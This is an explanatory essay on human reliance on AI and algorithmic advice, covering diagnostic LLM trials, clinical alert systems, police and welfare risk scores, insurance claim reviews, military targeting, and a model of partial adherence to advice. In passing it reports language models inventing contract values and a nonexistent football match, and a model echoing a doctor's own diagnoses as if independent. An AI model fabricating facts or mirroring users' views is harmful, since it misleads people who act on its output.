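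Suppose this doctor has 1,000 patients and an adviser that is right 80% of the time. For simplicity, we assume the doctor alone would do equally well on the cases the adviser gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

| | Patients | Right diagnoses without advice | Right diagnoses with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 800 | 560 | 680 | +120 |
| Advice is wrong | 200 | 140 | 100 | −40 |
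| All patients | 1,000 | 700 | 780 | +80 |

A trial that reported only the last row would show a gain of eight percentage points, but not that the advice caused wrong diagnoses for at least 40 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without it. The average also leaves out how serious each mistake is. If the new errors were more than three times as harmful as the ones the advice prevented, patients would be worse off overall despite the better score.

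*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers of 46 physicians with and without help from a large language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 64.6% of the time and gave way in about a third of cases.

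These rates give a rough break-even point if physicians who already agree with the model keep their answers, and if their accuracy alone is the same whether the model is right or wrong. Then $q_1$ is about 0.90 and $q_0$ about 0.46, and the break-even point is again 57%. A more accurate doctor who switches just as readily would need a more accurate model. A doctor who is right 90% of the time alone would break even only if the model were right 83% of the time, because that doctor has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

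### Errors planted in half the cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial later published in NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong AI advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

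The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and the next steps. Graders gave points for each part, so a physician could choose the wrong diagnosis and still earn a decent score.

The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. In the preprint, the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

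The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. The registered plan compares the groups across all cases, which would include the three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the recommendations, so the planted errors couldn't affect them.

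The trial doesn't show whether those physicians would have done better without AI, because they all had access to a chatbot. The results are evidence about the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$, but not about $u$. All the physicians had also taken the course. It clearly didn't make them immune to wrong advice, but there was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

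Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result may have little to do with AI. Wrong information is known to mislead doctors whatever its source, so a colleague's mistake would probably lower their scores too. A doctor who reads "migraine" in a referral letter, for example, may well stop looking for a bleed.

The objection is sound as a reading of the trial, which compared wrong advice with right advice and never varied who gave it.

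A trial could separate the two accounts by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis in the same words, telling one group that it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a colleague. A third group would get no advice. If accuracy fell equally in the first two groups compared with the third, doctors would be no more swayed by a chatbot than by a colleague. A larger fall in the chatbot group would mean that attributing the advice to a chatbot made it more persuasive.

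Even that result would not quite prove automation bias, because doctors who know that a chatbot is right more often than their colleagues have reason to give its advice more weight. The trial would also need to include right advice under both labels and a measure of how reliable each source is.

Whether the harm comes from AI advice in particular or from any wrong suggestion affects how a hospital should respond more than how much danger it faces. If any wrong suggestion can cause the harm, doctors may benefit more from writing down their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's than from taking a course about chatbots.

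Older experiments on reading medical images leave the same question open. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

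### Right advice that clinicians ignore

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. A doctor who has closed thirty pointless warnings from prescribing software in a morning may close the next one unread, even if it concerns a dangerous dose. Wrong warnings can also do harm when doctors follow them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors.

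A high override rate does not by itself show under-reliance, because clinicians may be right to override the alerts. Researchers also have to judge the alerts, as they have done at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions.

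In the first version, officers had to click a button for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem. Otherwise, it shows either a yellow bell that the officer may open or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much work it took to make the alerts bearable. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but addressing them all would have changed how the officers worked too drastically, so Penda loosened the threshold. A fault also made the software recheck half-written notes whenever an officer closed an alert, which set off another alert. When the check ran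 only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. For officers without it, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts changed little. Penda made the software faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, coached officers and told them how their rates compared with others'. The share then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

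In that later period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who rated the notes without knowing which officers had it. In the first month the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Coaching people to clear red alerts has its own risk, because an officer can improve their rate by obeying a wrong alert. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended green, which is partly reassuring, but about a third of the red visits had no treatment error. For tests, the error rates were nearly the same whether the visit ended red or green, so the officer could learn very little from those alerts.

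*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, this time without extra incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. With so few failures in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

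An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 full acceptances and the decisions on all 82 alerts not rated safe, there would still be at least 439 cases in which an officer set aside some or all of a sound recommendation without good reason. Officers may have known things that the records left out, such as what a patient could afford. Even so, under-reliance seems to have been much more common than over-reliance here.

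A two-week measure may also miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with helping to catch a heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A specialist confirmed the defect. Without the referral, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later.

Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result could also mean that the doctors made little use of the assessments.

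### Doctors with an AI, and the AI alone

Whether advice helps doctors and whether doctors improve on it are separate questions. In a 2024 trial, physicians with an LLM did no better than physicians without one, and significantly worse than the LLM alone. One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to question the LLM well.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed a written case, and the program then listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The design clearly helped the 70 clinicians, who averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either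 group that used it, so there is no sign that the doctors improved on the model's performance.

Some scores fell despite the overall gain. Among clinicians who gave an answer before consulting the model, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

Having the doctor go first had another drawback, because the model could see the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the model went first. A doctor who wants a second opinion may therefore get back their own diagnoses, which would look like independent support.

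Other trials had similar results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and *AI Consilium* notes that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians did much better with assistance but still worse than the model. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that collaboration had no consistent advantage over AI alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a rheumatology trial in which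 a certified diagnostic model saved time without improving accuracy.

When a model scores higher alone than it does with a doctor, the doctor has lost more points on that test by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. That is a serious problem for the claim that a doctor's veto makes a system safer. But written cases make the model look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which findings to record. On a ward, the doctor supplies much of the model's information and may notice when the description doesn't fit the patient.

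### What changes how far doctors rely on advice

Experience protects somewhat against wrong advice, but not reliably. In the mammogram study, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the share for inexperienced readers. But Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no difference. Experienced doctors may also reject more good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 studies, found that junior clinicians gain more from AI than senior ones. By the break-even formula, juniors would gain more even if both groups judged advice equally well, because juniors make more errors for the advice to correct.

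The claim that time pressure makes clinicians follow wrong advice rests more on argument than on measurement. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are hurried, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. That is plausible, but hurry could also make clinicians reject right advice more often. People short of time probably do whatever takes least effort, so they would accept a pre-filled order but dismiss a pop-up if following it meant rewriting a plan. None of the trials described here randomly varied how long doctors had.

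Confidence can lead a doctor to keep a wrong answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after getting the AI's help, so they kept more than half. Advice can also raise confidence without improving the answer. Nearly all of Everett and colleagues' participants said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, presumably including some whose scores had fallen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to match doctors' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

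The effect of case difficulty depends on whether doctors and the AI tend to err on the same cases. In the earlier example, a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time with an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If the adviser errs on cases that the doctor alone would get right only half the time, its wrong advice causes no net increase in errors, because the doctor is still right half the time after reading it. If it errs on cases that the doctor alone would get right 90% of the time, wrong advice adds eight errors per 100 patients and right advice removes sixteen. Average accuracy with advice is 78% in both situations. To tell them apart, researchers need to record each doctor's answer before showing the advice and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

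## Officials, case reviewers and military analysts under AI advice

Officials who act on AI advice work under different conditions from doctors. A clinical officer at Penda Health could dismiss a red alert and carry on, but a counsellor at a Polish job centre who disagreed with the computer's recommendation had to type out a justification that the ministry could check. Officials may have hundreds of cases each. The people they decide about often don't know what the advice was, so they can't point out any wrong facts it was based on.

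Blame can also be one-sided. If an official follows the advice and something goes wrong, they can say that they followed the procedure. If they override it and something goes wrong, the decision looks like theirs alone. Suppose an official thinks the advice in a case is wrong with probability $p$. They expect blame $b$ for following wrong advice and blame $B$ for overriding right advice, and any override costs them effort $k$. If they consider only their own interests, they override when

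$$p\,b > (1-p)\,B + k$$

With $b = 1$, $B = 4$ and $k = 0.5$, an official overrides the advice only if they are more than 90% sure that it is wrong. An official who is 80% sure follows it anyway. This official has not given the advice too much weight, so the problem isn't automation bias. A shorter form might help them a lot, but a course on the limits of algorithms would do little. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists a lack of power, time or courage separately from automation bias among the ways human oversight fails.

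### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in most parts of Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form in VioGén, a system that the Interior Ministry launched in 2007. The form asks, for example, whether the man used a weapon. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. It is a statistical checklist with fixed cut-offs and does not learn from new cases. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest risk levels, while at the highest they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home.

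The current rules, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in June 2025. An officer may raise the level on evidence that the form doesn't capture, but may not lower it. There is a good reason for this restriction, since wrongly lowering a level could lead to a woman's death. The protective measures for each level are compulsory. The instruction also describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not they agree with the software, but this is true only when they think the level is too low.

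Officers have rarely changed the level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that they kept it in 95% of cases, a figure taken from a 2014 thesis. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025), a reprint from the New York Times, also gives about 95%. Both figures predate the current rules, and neither shows how many of the unchanged levels were wrong.

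Effort and scarce resources seem to explain why there are so few increases better than one-sided blame does, because nobody is likely to punish an officer for protecting a woman too much. According to Eticas, the designers set the cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection, so an officer who raises a level asks for police hours that may not exist. An officer who can't arrange all the compulsory measures has to take the case to a superior. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers relied on the scores more heavily when the pandemic added to their workload.

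When police accept a low risk score, a victim can be left without protection. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the VioGén software rated low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. The New York Times found dozens of killings among women whom the software had rated at low or no risk.

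Those deaths don't show that the scores are worse than officers' own judgement would be. At the end of October 2025, 89,006 of 104,770 active cases were rated low and 14,753 medium, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). Because about six times as many cases were rated low, the two levels would have the same number of killings even if a woman rated medium were six times as likely to be killed. A higher rating doesn't guarantee safety either, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* shows.

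Spanish officials credit VioGén with reducing repeat attacks. Testing that claim properly would require a control group, which researchers cited by Eticas consider impossible for legal and ethical reasons.

In at least one case, officers made a woman's protection worse by overriding the algorithm. In September 2020, Spain's National Court found against the Interior Ministry over the Civil Guard's poor protection of her (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The algorithm had rated her low risk, but the officers recorded the level below that, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), without making further inquiries. The 2025 rules abolished that level, partly because some women who received it later suffered serious assaults.

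Women have also had little chance to correct the assessment. Only 35% knew their score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The new instruction requires the police to tell each woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, through a channel that leaves a legal record. A woman who is told that her file shows no weapon can now say that there was one, although only the officer may fill in the form.

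### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how it worked in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

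Counsellors could change the profile in either direction, but they had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to ministry data, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they did so in only 0.58% of all cases. Other estimates of the share of cases are higher but below 4%.

Job-centre counsellors rarely overrode the tool, even though many staff thought poorly of it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work. The Zurich nurses likewise mostly followed their dosing program despite thinking little of it.

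They also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average profiling interview lasted about five minutes. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds on average for each of the 16 questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well caseworkers oversee such a system, whereas research on over-reliance had concentrated on the limits of people's thinking.

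Yet counsellors had far more influence over the result than 0.58% suggests, because they chose the answers the program scored. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" when the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that some clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

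An official who doesn't want to write a justification for overriding the computer can enter different answers to get a different result. The log then shows that the official and the computer agreed. This discretion can help people or hurt them. Unemployed people in Poland had little chance of noticing it, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the answer options for fear that people would tailor their answers.

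It is also hard to say which of the program's recommendations were wrong, because the ministry tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding a job. HIIG gives the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. A counsellor could know that a client needed training and still be unable to show that the program had erred by its own standard.

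The scoring rules became public only after a court judgment. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of profiling in 2018, after a long campaign by the digital-rights group Panoptykon. The government dropped the system the following year, which five years of counsellors' overrides had not led it to do.

### Judges who can ignore the score

American judges are much freer to disagree with a risk score. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

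In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high risk. Judges have long shown mercy to the young because they consider them less culpable. Overriding the tool for this reason is a mistake only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent reoffending.

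A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner test of what a score adds to a judge's decisions. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a follow-up analysis, found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. In the diagnostic trials, by contrast, the model alone usually did at least as well as doctors who had its help.

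So being able to override a score easily doesn't make overriding it useful, and a judge who mostly ignores a score may lose nothing by it. But judges can't tell whether a score is worth following unless somebody has tested the tool and explained it to them. *Judging the algorithm* (2022) describes judges in Spain's Basque Country who received a tool for assessing the risk of partner violence but too little training in how such algorithms work.

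### Which advice people choose to follow

Field studies can rarely separate the effect of advice from the effect of its source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did so. Some participants received a prediction that supposedly came from an algorithm, and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which gave no support to the idea that people defer to machines in particular. The trial of wrong diagnostic advice did not include this comparison.

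The second experiment tested 904 people for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

This matters even when the advice is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in each of two groups. If reviewers catch half the mistakes in the group they favour and a fifth of those in the other, 5% of honest applicants in the first group and 8% in the second remain wrongly flagged. The reviewers have reduced the errors in both groups but created a disparity that wasn't in the algorithm's advice.

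But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone implies.

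*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. A reviewer who judges one file at a time may not be able to see that a system rejects too many women, because each rejection can look reasonable. Noticing the pattern takes statistics on many cases, which an auditor can collect but a loan officer usually can't. But selective adherence comes from the reviewer's own beliefs, so better information about the algorithm would not necessarily remove it.

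In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system, advice from a human analyst, or no advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. Averaging all the participants together would hide both tendencies. However, the participants were members of the public, and a trained analyst who has watched a particular system fail has knowledge that general familiarity with AI doesn't provide.

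### Insurance claims reviewed in about a second

Some reviews are so fast that the reviewer's opinion of the advice hardly matters. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported on a program at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims when a test didn't match the diagnoses the company accepted for it. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

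That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the program was simple sorting software for routine, low-cost tests and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. The reported review speed comes from company records, while the claim that such reviews break the law is an allegation by patients who sued.

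Even a reviewer who has time to disagree may have a strong reason not to. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. But a case manager who wanted to keep a slow-healing patient in care for an extra week would have to miss the target, so the target raised the cost of overriding, $k$.

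Patients' families who sued UnitedHealth alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten of the denials that people appealed were reversed. That inference is weak because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. The reversals do show that many people lost coverage they should have had, but they don't show how often the algorithm was wrong.

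### Target recommendations in Gaza

The most serious allegations about hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli military system that rated people in Gaza as likely members of armed groups. Yuval Abraham's report for +972 Magazine, "Lavender" (2024), relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mostly checking that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

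The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The military and the officers who spoke anonymously therefore agree that a database helped analysts. The claims about the time spent on each name, the error rate and the instructions to analysts rest on the officers' testimony. Several officers gave consistent accounts, but outsiders can't check them against military records.

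If the testimony is right, the length of the review is only part of the problem. Checking that a target is a man can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but however long an analyst spends on that check, it can't identify a civilian man whose phone use resembles a militant's.

The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) recalls how Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, judged in 1983 that an apparent nuclear attack was a false alarm. The essay says he had 30 minutes, and credits his understanding of the system's limits. It also asks whether someone in his position today would still have the power to override the system. One success can't show how reliable human review is, but Petrov had the knowledge to doubt the alarm and the time to think about it, both of which the officers in Abraham's report said they lacked.

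### Officials who act on a chatbot's answer

VioGén and the Polish profiling tool had a fixed purpose and published rules or a manual, but an official can create an advisory system with a general-purpose language model in an afternoon. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (ProPublica, 2025) describes how Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the US government's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that prompted a language model to label as "munchable" any contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without.

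The program showed the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model sometimes made up the contract's value. It put more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. Lavingia said that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output, and the department said that staff had reviewed the contracts. The overlap between the list and the cancellations doesn't prove that the model caused each cancellation. But a reviewer who starts from the model's list instead of the whole set of contracts may never look at a wasteful contract that the model passed.

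In Britain, a police intelligence report included a false claim generated by a chatbot. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to them to correct this, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired that month.

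The invented match was one of several inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban. A review by the police inspectorate found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the ban it already favoured. The safety group received the false claim as police intelligence, with nothing to indicate that a chatbot had produced it, so its members had no particular reason to look up the fixture.

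## Advice carried out in part, late or wrongly

Most of the doctors and officials described so far could accept or reject a single recommendation. But advice often comes as a plan with several steps, and people may skip some steps or carry them out late. Suppose an insulin program recommends a large dose before lunch and a full meal right after it. If the nurse gives the insulin but lunch arrives an hour late, the patient's blood glucose may fall dangerously low. A smaller dose would work less well with a prompt lunch, but it would be better advice on a ward where lunch is often late. So the plan that would work best if followed exactly can be bad advice, even when the adviser has the right aim and facts.

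### A model of partial adherence

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies this problem with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a series of decisions. At each step the world is in one of several *states*, such as a patient's stage of illness. The decision maker chooses an action, which brings a reward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on what happened earlier.

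A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *discount factor* $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later and a quarter as much two steps later. A policy's *return* is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

The policy that people actually carry out is a mixture:

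$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the policy the algorithm advises, the *baseline policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what the intermediary would do without advice, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective policy that results. The *adherence level* $\theta$ is the probability that the intermediary follows the advice at each step rather than the baseline policy. The model does not include people's reasons for overriding the advice, so a doctor who has spotted a mistake counts the same as one who is in a hurry.

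Low values of $\theta$ are realistic. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization finding that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

### When following half the advice is worse than ignoring it

Their main example has five states. The medical labels in the table below build on their suggestion that State 2 could be a newly introduced treatment.

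| State | Reward per step | Baseline policy goes to | Advised policy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | State 3 | State 2 |
| 2. New treatment | 0.1 | State 5 | State 4 |
| 3. Usual treatment | 0 | State 4 | State 5 |
| 4. Recovery | 1 | Stays there | Stays there |
| 5. No recovery | 0 | Stays there | Stays there |

The doctor's own policy and the algorithm's policy each contain a mistake that does no harm as long as people follow that policy from start to finish. The doctor would mishandle the new treatment in State 2, but never uses it without advice. The algorithm gives a bad instruction for State 3, but nobody who follows its advice from the start reaches that state.

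Without advice, the patient goes from State 1 to State 3 and then recovers. Recovery starts at the second step, so with a discount factor of 0.5 it is worth $0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.50$. If the doctor always follows the advice, the patient recovers just as soon and also collects the reward of 0.1 in State 2, which is worth 0.05 after discounting, so the return is 0.55.

Now suppose the doctor follows the advice half the time. Four routes are equally likely:

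| First choice | Second choice | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Advice | 1 → 2 → 4 | 0.55 |
| Advice | Baseline | 1 → 2 → 5 | 0.05 |
| Baseline | Advice | 1 → 3 → 5 | 0 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 1 → 3 → 4 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.275, about half of what the doctor would achieve by ignoring the advice. Half the patients end up in State 5, where neither policy would have sent them on its own. With these numbers, the advice helps only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time.

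The damage comes from switching policies partway through. If the doctor tossed a coin once for each patient and stuck with the result, half the patients would get 0.55 and half 0.50, for an average of 0.525. A hospital that counted individual steps would record 50% adherence either way, so the adherence rate alone can't show whether partial adherence is dangerous.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss has no upper bound. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which recommending the ideal plan does at least that much worse than giving no advice. In the example, the loss grows as the discount factor approaches 1, because a failure to recover then loses more future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect adherence would raise the return from 98.01 to 98.11, but 90% adherence lowers it to about 80.5.

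This worst-case result concerns the absolute size of the loss, which in this example is never more than half of the baseline return. The paper also simulates a patient with five levels of health and a choice of low, medium or high doses. When the baseline was always to give the low dose, advice that ignored partial adherence produced a return up to 6.5% lower than the best adjusted advice. When the baseline was always to give the high dose, there was almost no loss. So a designer needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

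Partial adherence can also beat both policies. If State 5 in the example gave a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, it would be the best place to end up. A doctor who followed the advice half the time would then average 0.775, compared with 0.50 for the baseline and 0.55 for the advice, because half the routes would lead to State 5. This is possible only because neither policy was the best one available. Going from State 2 to State 5 every time would average 1.05. When the advised policy is optimal for the right goal, departing from it can't raise the return.

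### Adjusting the advice to expected disobedience

The remedy is to choose the advice that gives the best results at people's actual adherence level, $\theta$. The designer adjusts the rewards and probabilities for the chance that people revert to the baseline, then solves the new problem by standard methods. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this adjusted advice never does worse than the baseline, and that its return never falls as adherence rises. If the designer knows only a range for $\theta$, using the lowest value gives the best guaranteed return.

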